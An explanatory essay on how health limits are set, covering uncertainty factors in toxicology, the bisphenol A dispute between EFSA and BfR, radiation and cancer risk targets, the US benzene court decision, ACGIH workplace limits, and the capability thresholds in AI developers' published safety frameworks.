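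Take the rat NOAEL of 5 again. Suppose measurements show that people who receive the same dose per kilogram as rats end up with 1.5 times as much of the chemical in their blood. Then 1.5 replaces the 4, and the total factor is

1.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 37.5.

The limit rises from 0.05 to 0.13 mg/kg per day. If people had eight times as much in their blood, the total factor would be 200 and the limit would fall to 0.025. Data can move a limit either way, but a company that expects a favourable result has a reason to pay for the study. The EPA's panel likewise expected such factors to create an incentive to fill data gaps.

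The defaults rest on little evidence. Renwick set the factor for differences in toxicokinetics among people using data on six medicines and an artificial sweetener in healthy adults. For five of the seven, the standard deviation was no more than 80% of the mean. On a bell curve with that spread, 99% of people fall below 2.9 times the mean, and Renwick rounded up to 4 because the studies were small. Martin and colleagues report that Renwick's data would have supported a factor of 10 for species differences in toxicokinetics alone. Renwick chose values that multiplied to 100, partly to avoid a "cataclysmic re-evaluation" of existing limits. The ICRP similarly cited stability as a reason for keeping its dose limits when its risk estimate changed.

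In practice, regulators have seldom had the data to replace a default factor. The EPA's panel found that most of the usable measurements concerned species differences in toxicokinetics, and that more economically important chemicals tended to have more data. A 1996 analysis of 392 EPA limits found that the agency had reduced the factor for human variation in only 15. It had cut the factor to 1 for nitrate, nitrite and fluoride because the evidence came from infants or children in the age ranges most at risk.

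Better data can give a limit a much stronger basis while barely changing it. *Re‐evaluation of sodium nitrate (E 251) and potassium nitrate (E 252)* describes how the UN bodies' committee on food additives calculated a limit for nitrate, a preservative, in two ways. The first used rats, which tolerated 370 mg/kg per day. Dividing by 100 gave a limit of 3.7 mg/kg per day. The second took into account that people convert some nitrate into nitrite, which had a no-effect level of 6 mg/kg per day. In people who convert unusually large amounts, about 20% of the nitrate becomes nitrite. Allowing for the different weights of the two ions, 40 mg/kg of nitrate would produce 6 mg/kg of nitrite in these people. Since this calculation already used human data and the most exposed people, the committee considered a factor of 10 enough, which gave a limit of 4.0 mg/kg per day. The two limits are close because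 the human data lowered the starting point by almost as much as they lowered the factor.

If companies did the missing studies on TFA and found no harm at lower doses, EFSA could drop the factor of 5, and the daily limit would rise from 0.014 to about 0.07 mg/kg. The same studies could also reveal a more sensitive effect and lower the limit. The prospect of a higher limit gives companies an incentive to produce data, but it works properly only if they cannot hide unwelcome results. EU pesticide law requires them to report new evidence of harm. Companies whose products form TFA did so in 2021, after one of their new studies found developmental harm in rabbits.

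## How much protection do uncertainty factors give?

When toxicologists divide by 100, they usually don't know how much more sensitive people are than rats to the chemical. But researchers have measured the difference for some substances, and the standard factors would have been large enough for most of them and too small for a sizeable minority. Most of the human data come from medicines.

### Checking the factors of 10

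In *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, Dourson and Stara (1983) made an early attempt to check the factors against data. For variation among individuals, they used 490 experiments that showed how steeply the death rate of rats rises with dose. They estimated how much the dose that kills half the rats must be cut so that only about 1 in 1,000 dies. A tenfold cut was enough in 92% of the experiments, and the average cut needed was 2.4-fold. But laboratory rats are much more alike than people are. Dourson and Stara also cite figures on children's sensitivity that suggest a human range of 18- to 30-fold.

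There was less evidence on differences between species. Per kilogram of body weight, rats tolerated 2.5 to 152 times as much of various poisonous metals as people did, with a geometric mean of 12. The mean was 11 for single doses of six pesticides but only 2.9 for repeated doses. The factor for short studies had better support. In 52 comparisons, the relevant dose in a two-year study was usually at least half the corresponding dose in a study of about three months, and the difference was less than tenfold in 96% of cases. Dourson and Stara concluded that the factors were not arbitrary, though their margin of safety varies.

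Martin and colleagues collected later comparisons, some of which are much less favourable.

| What researchers compared | Substances | Share for which 10 was too small |
|---|---|---|
| Mice with people | 61 cancer drugs | 37% |
| Rats with people | 61 cancer drugs | 19% |
| Dogs with people | 61 cancer drugs | 3% |
| Mice with rats (doses causing tumours) | 190 chemicals | 20% |
| Adult with newborn animals (lethal doses) | 238 chemicals | 14% |

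Much of the difference between mice and dogs comes from body size. Correcting for size gets the average about right, but individual chemicals still vary widely around that average.

Cancer drugs are also a poor model for food additives. Doctors usually inject the drugs, the patients are already very ill, and the highest tolerable dose by definition makes some patients sick. Martin and colleagues think nobody can tell whether the available data overstate or understate the risk from chemicals in general.

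### Handling a chemical and responding to it

The factor of 10 for human variation is the product of two factors of about 3.2, one for toxicokinetics (how the body handles a chemical) and one for toxicodynamics (how the body responds to it). One review of about 50 to 60 compounds, cited by Martin and colleagues, estimated that a factor of 3.2 fails to cover 9,000 people per million for toxicokinetics and 19,000 per million for toxicodynamics. It estimated that the full factor of 10 fails to cover only 162 per million, because few people are unusually sensitive in both ways.

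Some researchers have proposed that a reference dose should cause a minimal effect in fewer than 10 people per million, with 95% confidence. A rate of 162 per million is about 16 times that limit. A separate database gave a similar estimate for the typical chemical, with nearly 80 people per million still responding at a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of people. An estimate high enough to cover 95% of chemicals is 2,000 per million.

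These figures describe mostly healthy adults. Some people inherit nearly inactive versions of liver enzymes that break down many drugs. To protect 99% of them, the factor for handling alone would need to be as high as 26 for one such enzyme and 52 for another. The body can sometimes clear a chemical by another route, so a slow enzyme doesn't always mean a higher dose in the blood. Newborns also clear many substances slowly. In data on 44 drugs, the time needed to eliminate half the dose was more than 3.2 times the adult average in 70% of cases for premature babies in their first week, but in none for children older than two months.

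### Does caution multiply?

The usual complaint about uncertainty factors is that multiplying them compounds the caution in each. If a factor of 10 is nearly the worst case for species differences, and another is nearly the worst case for human variation, then 100 covers a chemical that is extreme in both respects, which should be rare. Adding a third factor of 10 covers a chemical that is extreme in three respects, which should be rarer still.

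Dourson and Stara show how much the choice of factors can change a limit. In their example, mice in a short study show no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram per day. Dividing by three factors of 10 gives a limit of 0.10. Average corrections of 2.4 for individual variation, 13.3 for the size of a mouse and 2.0 for the short study multiply to 64, which gives a limit of about 1.6, or 16 times as high. Dourson and Stara suggested reporting both ends as a range, but the upper end is hardly a safe level because an average correction is too small for many chemicals.

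Martin and colleagues reply that the factors were never worst cases. Renwick, who proposed splitting them, called them adequate rather than extreme. If so, whether multiplying them produces too much caution depends on the distributions, and a small calculation shows how.

Assume that the factor a chemical really needs follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a median and a geometric standard deviation (GSD), and about two-thirds of chemicals lie within one GSD of the median, multiplying or dividing. From the cancer drugs and a database of mostly healthy adults, Martin and colleagues take a median of about 3.9 and a GSD of 3.45 for going from rats to people, and a median of 3.8 and a GSD of 4.3 for going from typical people to sensitive ones. If the two are independent, the medians multiply:

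3.9 × 3.8 ≈ 15.

The spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, using natural logarithms:

σ = √[(ln 3.45)² + (ln 4.3)²] ≈ 1.91.

An uncertainty factor of 100 is enough for about 84% of chemicals. On the bell curve, ln 100 lies (ln 100 − ln 15) ÷ 1.91 ≈ 0.99 standard deviations above the mean, and 84% of the area is below that point.

| | Rat to human | Person to person | Both together |
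|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed | 3.9 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Default factor | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of chemicals the default covers | 78% | 75% | 84% |
| Factor that would cover 95% | 30 | 42 | 350 |

The complaint that multiplying uncertainty factors overstates the total needed is mathematically correct. A combined factor of 350 is enough to cover 95% of chemicals, while multiplying the two 95% factors gives 30 × 42 = 1,260. But the default factors of 10 are well below 30 and 42. In these data, multiplying them to get 100 raises coverage only from about three-quarters of chemicals to 84%, which leaves roughly one chemical in six needing a larger factor.

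The result depends on the data used. Across the analyses that Martin and colleagues reviewed, the share of chemicals needing a factor above 100 ranged from under 5% to nearly 40%. A chemical that needs a larger factor than the one applied does not necessarily hurt anyone, because people may take in far less than the limit.

### Many chemicals at once

Regulators set most limits for one chemical at a time, but people take in many. Toxicologists no longer expect the factor of 100 to cover combined effects. The European Commission's scientific committees argued, however, that a mixture of chemicals that act in different ways poses negligible risk if each chemical meets its intended level of protection.

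Under *independent action*, each chemical has a separate chance of causing harm. A hundred chemicals that each affect 0.01% of people would together affect about 1% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). The committees' conclusion therefore requires exposure at each limit to carry practically no risk, which nobody has shown.

Under *dose addition*, chemicals behave like dilutions of one another, so doses that are harmless separately can add up to a harmful one. If ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way and someone takes in each at its limit, a hundredth of its NOAEL, the combined dose is equivalent to a tenth of a NOAEL and the margin shrinks from 100 to 10. With a hundred such chemicals, no margin would remain. Martin and colleagues report that dose addition has predicted the effects of mixtures in mammals well. They found no case in which independent action did so for chemicals that cause the same harm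 by different mechanisms.

Few people would take in a hundred similar chemicals, each at its limit. To know how close anyone comes, a regulator would need records of that person's intake of every relevant chemical, and these generally don't exist. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest building extra protection into each single-chemical limit, possibly through another uncertainty factor. That would protect people against mixtures nobody has studied, but it would also tighten limits on chemicals that rarely occur together.

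### Putting a risk on the safe dose

The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme has developed a way to replace the fixed factors with distributions. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015), developed alongside that project, sets out the method. A regulator using it first chooses the size of effect to prevent, the share of people who may still experience it, and the confidence required. For example, the regulator might require 95% confidence that no more than 1% of people would lose 5% or more of their body weight.

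The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the benchmark dose for the chosen effect in animals, with its uncertainty.
2. Convert this to a dose for the median person. The conversion corrects for body size, then allows for the chance that people are more or less sensitive than the animal to this particular chemical. By default, this second part has a median of 1 and a GSD of 2.
3. Move from the median person to the sensitive one. Sensitivity among people follows a lognormal distribution, but its width differs between chemicals and is itself uncertain.

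A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the human dose, and repeats this millions of times. The limit is the dose that 95% of the results exceed.

In one set of rat data, the dose that caused a 5% loss of weight was between 5.6 and 11 mg/kg per day. The estimated dose at which 1% of people would lose that much was between 0.031 and 1.4 mg/kg per day, and the probabilistic limit is the lower end of that range, 0.031. The default method divides 5.6 by 100, which gives 0.056. In this example, the default limit is nearly twice the probabilistic one, so it gives somewhat less than 95% confidence that no more than 1% of people would be affected.

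The new limit is an estimate of f, the link between dose and harm, whereas the old one was only a margin. A regulator can use it to weigh the cost of reducing exposure against the number of people protected, and to see what happens both at and above the limit. *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX* applies both methods to an industrial chemical, so the approach has already been used outside textbook examples.

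One person in a hundred is still a lot of people, however, and the estimates are much less certain for rarer harm. With Chiu and Slob's default distributions, the factor needed to protect all but the most sensitive 1% has a median of 5.7 and a 90% interval from about 2 to 41. To protect all but 1 in 100,000, the median rises to 24 and the top of the interval to about 900. No study has enough people to measure sensitivity that rare, so these figures assume that the lognormal curve holds in its extreme tail. It may not, for instance if a small group of people lacks an enzyme that everyone else has. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* also notes that a regulator needs to understand the biology behind risks too small to measure in order to choose a model for them.

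### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. Regulators have studied it for decades, but their estimates of a tolerable daily intake have moved further apart.

| Year | Agency | Tolerable intake, nanograms per kg per day | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | Body and organ weights in rats and mice |
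| 2015 | EFSA (provisional) | 4,000 | Kidney weight in mice |
| 2021 | EFSA (draft) | 0.04 | Immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | EFSA | 0.2 | Immune cells in mice |
| 2023 | German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) | 200 | Sperm count in rats |

EFSA cut its own value for BPA 20,000-fold between 2015 and 2023. EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) bases the new value on a study in which pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing BPA. In the offspring, the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation, rose from about 1.2% to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. EFSA calculated a starting dose of 530 nanograms per kilogram per day from these results.

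To convert the mouse dose to a human dose, EFSA replaced the standard toxicokinetic factor of 4 with measurements of BPA in blood. These implied that a person needs only 0.0155 times the mouse dose per kilogram to have the same exposure in the blood, which meant dividing by about 65 instead of 4. The human starting dose was therefore 530 × 0.0155 = 8.2 nanograms. EFSA divided this by 50, the product of 2.5 for species differences in response, 10 for human variation and an extra 2. It included the extra 2 because it estimated a 57–73% probability that BPA causes some other effect at an even lower dose.

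BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* disputes almost every step in EFSA's calculation before the final division. The mice with more Th17 cells showed no sign of illness. They lived in polycarbonate cages and ate feed that nobody had tested for BPA, so their true dose is unclear. In a large US study, rats received up to 25 million nanograms per kilogram per day without harm to their immune systems. BfR also says that EFSA's mouse-to-human conversion relies on blood measurements from one or two animals at a time over a single hour, and that this alone makes the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

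BfR's limit is 1,000 times EFSA's. The different starting doses in animals, 530 and 26,000 nanograms, account for a factor of about 49, and the steps from animal dose to human limit account for the remaining factor of about 20. Whether the human-variation factor should be 10 or 20 matters little by comparison. A probabilistic calculation wouldn't settle the dispute, because Chiu and Slob's method requires a prior decision that the animal effect is relevant to people.

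Whether ordinary diets look safe depends on which limit is used. EFSA previously estimated that adults consumed 120 to 390 nanograms per kilogram per day from food. That is hundreds or thousands of times EFSA's new limit, but between about half and twice BfR's. Intake has probably fallen since those estimates.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also objected, and EFSA and EMA (2023) published a report on their differences. But *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends the cut, partly because EFSA considered academic studies as well as those that follow official test guidelines. Dozens of European and American scientists endorsed the lower value in April 2024, according to AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent*. A month later, the German Research Foundation's food safety commission sided with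 the critics in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024), which calls the Th17 study an inadequate basis for a limit, mainly because nobody has independently confirmed the result or linked it to disease.

Leist and colleagues propose letting agencies commission a decisive experiment when published studies conflict this badly. For BPA, that seems a better use of money than refining the uncertainty factors. The European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food in December 2024, without waiting for such an experiment, and gave manufacturers transition periods.

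## How much risk do the limits allow, and who decides?

To estimate how many people would fall ill if they were exposed at a limit of 50 mSv a year, or of 0.014 mg/kg per day, analysts have to convert the limit into a probability of harm. For radiation, they multiply the dose by a risk coefficient. Toxicologists can do much the same for chemicals they treat as having no threshold, mainly those that cause cancer by damaging DNA. Converted this way, the limits and targets of US agencies range from a lifetime risk of one in a million to as much as one in five.

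### From a slope factor to a limit

The EPA describes how strongly such a chemical causes cancer by its *slope factor*, the extra lifetime probability of cancer for each milligram per kilogram taken in every day. Suppose the lower bound on the dose that gives cancer to an extra 10% of animals, converted to a human equivalent, is 2 mg/kg per day. A straight line from that point down to zero has a slope of 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 per mg/kg per day. The risk is the slope multiplied by the dose, so a regulator who will accept one cancer in a million people sets the limit at

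0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 mg/kg per day.

For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 1.4 micrograms a day. If it all came from two litres of drinking water, the water could contain 0.7 micrograms per litre. A risk target of 1 in 10,000 would allow a hundred times as much. The tolerable risk, R*, is an explicit term in this calculation, so anyone who disagrees with the value can substitute another.

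If toxicologists had thought the same chemical had a threshold, they would probably have divided the 2 mg/kg by 100 and set the limit at 0.02 mg/kg. If the straight line is actually right, the risk at that limit is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The choice between two models of how the chemical acts therefore changes the limit a thousandfold. It can also lead an agency to allow a risk that it would reject if it knew how large the risk was.

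The slope tends to overestimate the risk because it starts from the lower bound on the dose. A stated risk of "one in a million" therefore means "probably no more than one in a million", and the true risk might be zero.

The target is a convention. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million as the standard for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. In 1977 it settled on 1 in 1 million. The EPA generally uses a range of 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 when it decides how thoroughly to clean up polluted land.

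### The limits on one scale

In the US, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) gives advice on workplace chemicals, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes and enforces the rules. According to Pappas, NIOSH advises employers to reduce exposures that would add more than one cancer per 10,000 workers, and OSHA regards one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk.

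| Limit or target | Lifetime risk | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, strict end of range | 1 in 1,000,000 | Cancer |
| EPA, lenient end of range | 1 in 10,000 | Cancer |
| NIOSH guidance for workers | 1 in 10,000 | Cancer |
| OSHA's level for a significant risk | 1 in 1,000 | Death |
| Public radiation limit, 1 mSv every year | 1 in 290 | Death from cancer |
| Worker receiving 20 mSv every year, ICRP coefficient | 1 in 25 | Detriment |
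| Worker receiving 50 mSv every year, ICRP coefficient | 1 in 10 | Detriment |
| Worker receiving 50 mSv every year, Richardson's estimate | 1 in 5 | Cancer |

The NRC calculated that exposure at the public limit of 1 mSv a year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. The increase of 0.35 percentage points equals 70 years at 1 mSv a year multiplied by a risk of 5% per sievert. This added risk is 35 times the lenient end of the EPA's range and 3,500 times the strict end.

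Part of this difference can be defended. An EPA target usually applies to one chemical or one polluted site, whereas the dose limit caps a person's total exposure from all regulated sources. The NRC's figure is also closer to a best estimate, while the EPA's slopes are upper bounds. But neither point comes close to explaining a factor of several thousand. Radiation protection specialists and chemical regulators have accepted different levels of risk, and their different units make this easy to miss.

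### Ten per cent or twenty?

The last figure in the table comes from David Richardson, the epidemiologist who led the INWORKS study of nuclear workers. He told Pappas that receiving 50 mSv every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer, far above what is "typically deemed acceptable" for carcinogens at work.

The ICRP's coefficient gives half as much. Over 47 years, 50 mSv a year adds up to 2.35 sieverts, and 2.35 × 4.2% is about 10%. The ICRP's halving of solid-cancer risk at low doses is enough to explain the gap. With the INWORKS slope of 0.52 per gray, a career dose of 2.35 gray multiplies the death rate from solid cancer by

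1 + (0.52 × 2.35) ≈ 2.2.

Suppose 20% of people would die of solid cancer without the exposure. At 2.2 times the usual rate, the share who do not die of it falls from 80% to roughly 0.8^2.2, or 61%. About 39% then die of solid cancer, an increase of 19 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it assumes the worker received the whole dose before reaching the ages at which most cancer deaths occur.

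The definition of harm may also matter, because the ICRP's figure is for detriment and Richardson spoke of cancer risk. If every cancer except skin cancer is counted equally, the ICRP's model for the whole population gives a risk of about 16% at 2.35 sieverts. That overestimates the risk to workers, because the model includes children.

### At the limit and below it

Very few workers receive 50 mSv every year. The average career dose in INWORKS was about 18 mSv, less than half of what US rules allow in a single year. At the ICRP's 4.2% per sievert, that dose carries a lifetime detriment of about 1 in 1,300. The INWORKS slope gives a risk of death closer to 1 in 500. These estimates fall on either side of OSHA's 1 in 1,000, so the average nuclear worker's risk is comparable to the level that concerns OSHA in other industries, even though the risk at the limit is 100 or 200 times higher.

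The public's position is similar. Pappas reports that nuclear plants currently aim to keep the dose from their wastewater to 0.03 mSv a year or less, an objective that comes from ALARA. By the NRC's method, 70 years at that dose adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, the lenient end of the EPA's range. At the action level of 0.25 mSv a year that the NRC has proposed instead, the risk would be about 1 in 1,100. The health physicist Amir Bahadori told Pappas it was not clear that doses would stay low without pressure from regulators.

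A table of risks at the limit therefore shows how much harm the rules would permit if everyone did only what the limit required. It is a poor guide to how many people a system actually harms. The amount of harm permitted would matter more if ALARA were removed.

### The benzene decision

OSHA's 1 in 1,000 comes from an example in a court judgment. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene, an ingredient of petrol that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1. It did not estimate how many deaths this would prevent. Its policy was to assume no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. Oil companies and others sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the rule down, five to four.

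Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the court. He held that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that before tightening a limit, OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk under the existing one. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

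Those two numbers differ by a factor of a million. Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant, which he considered largely a policy question. OSHA has used 1 in 1,000 as its guide ever since.

The other justices disagreed about who should have made the choice, though none of the opinions treated it as one for scientists. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the rule because he thought Congress had to decide how to weigh workers' lives against costs, and could not hand that decision to an agency. The four dissenters thought that Congress had validly given the choice to OSHA, and that the plurality was replacing the law with its own view of regulation.

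A separate argument for 1 in 1,000 compares the risk from carcinogens with the risk of ordinary work. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011) puts the risk of fatal injury at work at about 1 in 1,000 even in workplaces that use no industrial chemicals, and reports that specialists have used this to justify accepting the same risk from carcinogens. The ICRP made a similar comparison in 1977, but its benchmark of one death per 10,000 workers a year adds up to about 1 in 200 over a 47-year career. Both comparisons assume that a hazardous substance should be no worse than ordinary work, but they produced levels of tolerable risk nearly five times apart. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) observe in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* that regulators who used 1 in 1,000 rarely explained it.

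After the judgment, OSHA estimated the risk from benzene and, in 1987, brought back the limit of 1 ppm. It calculated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 45 years at the new one would still cause about 10, which is ten times the 1 in 1,000 risk that OSHA calls significant. The law requires OSHA to protect workers only as far as is feasible, and the agency did not think industry could do better. OSHA uses the 1 in 1,000 level to decide when it may act, not to cap the risk that remains afterwards.

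### Separating the estimate from the choice

Three years after the benzene decision, the US National Research Council proposed distinguishing *risk assessment* from *risk management* in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Assessors would establish whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people encounter and, from these, how large the risk is. Managers would then decide what to do about the risk, considering costs, law and public values. In the notation used here, assessors estimate f and managers choose R*. The council wanted agencies to keep the two tasks distinct in their reasoning and documents, but advised against moving them into separate organisations.

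In 2012, for example, NRC staff recommended developing the case for a lower worker dose limit, and the commissioners, who are political appointees, refused. Whether or not they chose well, anyone can see that the decision was made by the people with authority to decide how much risk to allow.

Science and policy are harder to separate within the assessment itself. The National Research Council recognised that data often leave several defensible assumptions open, and that choosing between them involves policy as well as science. Examples include the ICRP's factor of 2 for low doses, the toxicologist's factor of 10, and the straight-line extrapolation of risk down to zero dose. Assessors who choose a more cautious assumption lower the limit, as managers do when they choose a smaller R*, but people outside the field are less likely to notice the assessors' choice.

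Toxicologists also changed their vocabulary. From about 1950 to 1980 they spoke of "safety factors", according to Paustenbach and colleagues. The EPA preferred "uncertainty factor" because "safety" suggested an absence of risk that the data could not establish. It also replaced "acceptable daily intake" with "reference dose" because deciding what is acceptable was a job for managers.

The new words are more accurate, but they can make a choice about values sound like a statement about missing data. Paustenbach and colleagues explain that regulators use smaller uncertainty factors for workers than for the public partly because workers are healthier adults who spend only 40 hours a week at work. They also list differences in what counts as "acceptable risk". If those differences affect the size of the factor, the factor partly reflects R*.

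The EPA once set a public limit for the solvent methyl ethyl ketone of about 1 milligram per cubic metre of air, by dividing an animal result of 2,978 milligrams per cubic metre by a combined factor of 3,000. Paustenbach and colleagues thought 3,000 excessive. In 1976 the most widely used American workplace limit for the same solvent was 200 ppm, or about 590 milligrams per cubic metre. Working hours account for a factor of about four of the difference between the two limits. The rest reflects different data, assumptions about who is exposed and ideas of acceptable risk, but nobody can work out from the limits alone how much each contributes.

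### Limits that followed practice

That workplace limit came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. Since the 1940s, a volunteer committee has published *threshold limit values* for substances in air, which are concentrations it believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. In the early 1970s, OSHA made almost all of the 1968 list law, and many other countries copied it.

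Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested ACGIH's limits against the human studies that ACGIH had cited to support them. They looked for studies that had measured both the concentration in the air and the number of people affected, first for the 1976 limits and then for the 1986 limits.

| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
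| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| Share of them affected | 17% | 14% |
| r², exposure relative to the limit and share affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r², limit and exposures measured in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In the 1976 data, how far an exposure was above or below the limit barely predicted how many people were affected. If the limits marked the edge of harm, few people should have been affected at or below them, and a clearly larger share above them. The limits did correlate with the concentrations researchers had found, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that most of the limits represented what the committee thought industry could achieve.

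Their statistics are weaker than they first appear. Most of the groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and the effects ranged from a sore nose to lung disease. The 17% was not adjusted for complaints among unexposed people, so some of those affected might have had the same complaints anyway. Even a limit based purely on health could track workplace exposures, because employers tend to keep more poisonous substances at lower concentrations. The 0.61 for 1986 is partly an artefact, because Roach and Rappaport collected only studies with exposures at or below the limit, so a substance with a very low limit could contribute only very low exposures. The 0.26 for 1976 is fairer because it includes exposures above the limits.

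Roach and Rappaport made a more damaging comparison that needs no statistics. For 28 substances, they compared the committee's stated reason for a limit with what the cited study had found at exposures below it. In 21 cases, the study had reported harm or irritation at those exposures. For instance, the allyl alcohol limit of 2 ppm was meant to prevent irritation in most people, but two of six volunteers had nasal irritation at 0.78 ppm. For benzene, the committee believed in 1976 that 25 ppm would prevent serious blood changes, but in a study of workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm, six of 47 had low haemoglobin. Only five of the 28 limits matched the evidence, and ACGIH later lowered three of those.

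Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, had more or less described the method in 1968. He argued that decades of industrial experience could yield "realistic" limits for substances such as lead and mercury, without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering" of factories.

Unlike the AI companies that now write their own capability thresholds, ACGIH did not make the substances it limited. Critics still thought that manufacturers had influenced it. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that unpublished company communications were important in setting limits for 104 substances and were the only documented basis for 15 of them.

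According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, ACGIH replied to both papers and insisted that the criticisms were inaccurate, and the argument was likely to go on for years. ACGIH is now more open about what the limits can do, and warns in its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* that they are not "fine lines between safe and dangerous conditions" and will not adequately protect every worker. Feasibility has also affected how many workers "nearly all" leaves out. Paustenbach and colleagues explain that specialists traditionally considered it infeasible, for engineering or economic reasons, to keep concentrations low enough to protect highly susceptible people.

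It can be reasonable to consider feasibility when setting limits. The Soviet Union set many limits low enough to rule out even reversible effects, but the ILO Encyclopaedia finds little sign that its factories ever met them. NIOSH once advised keeping most carcinogens at the "lowest feasible concentration". Its *New Policy* replaces that phrase with numerical limits wherever the data allow, but still considers whether employers have the technology to meet them. ACGIH's mistake was presenting its limits as findings about health. A worker who read that nearly all workers were safe at 25 ppm of benzene could not tell how much that number was based on medical evidence and how much on what factory ventilation could achieve.

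Some American states and cities then based limits for outdoor air on ACGIH's numbers, although ACGIH says the numbers are not for that purpose. *TLVs and Air Pollution Policy* used the EPA's slope data to calculate the cancer risk that those outdoor limits left for people living nearby. This reverses the one-in-a-million calculation, which starts with a risk and works out the exposure.

In 1989 OSHA tried to replace its ageing workplace limits all at once, relying heavily on ACGIH's newer list. Three years later a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. Following the benzene decision, the court held that OSHA had to show a significant risk for each of the 428 substances separately and had not done so. The older limits came back into force, and OSHA still enforces most of them. It had never shown a significant risk for those either, but it had adopted them before the Supreme Court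 required it to do so.

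## What do AI capability thresholds measure, and how are they justified?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework of thresholds for their own models. As of late 2026, the frameworks cover roughly the same dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do and others on how much harm would follow, but none includes a probability of harm.

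### The thresholds in force

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's framework (updated September 2025).

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower level: significant help to people with basic technical training. Higher level: a substitute for scarce world-class specialists | None | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress |
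| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices with a known threat. Critical: help to experts with a highly dangerous new one | High: removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a research team's work |

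*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the wording of the cyber thresholds and classes both of OpenAI's levels as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind also has to judge how much more harm people would do with the model than without it. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

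Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, since expected harm combines probability and severity. But it gives no number for either, so an outsider who knew everything about a model's abilities still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's wording is easier to test but less directly tied to harm.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but did not yet set a threshold or safeguards, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. It still tests its models' cyber abilities, but its policy does not commit it to adding safeguards in response to any result. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a further set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues used the version of Google DeepMind's policy from before that change.

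### What happens when a model crosses one

At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, checks on users exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways to bypass the filters, and security against model theft. At the higher threshold, it extends protections at least as strong to more uses of the model and advises policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early.

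Anthropic lists these plans beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher biological threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that its model does not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if attackers are well resourced. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had previously pledged to stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead".

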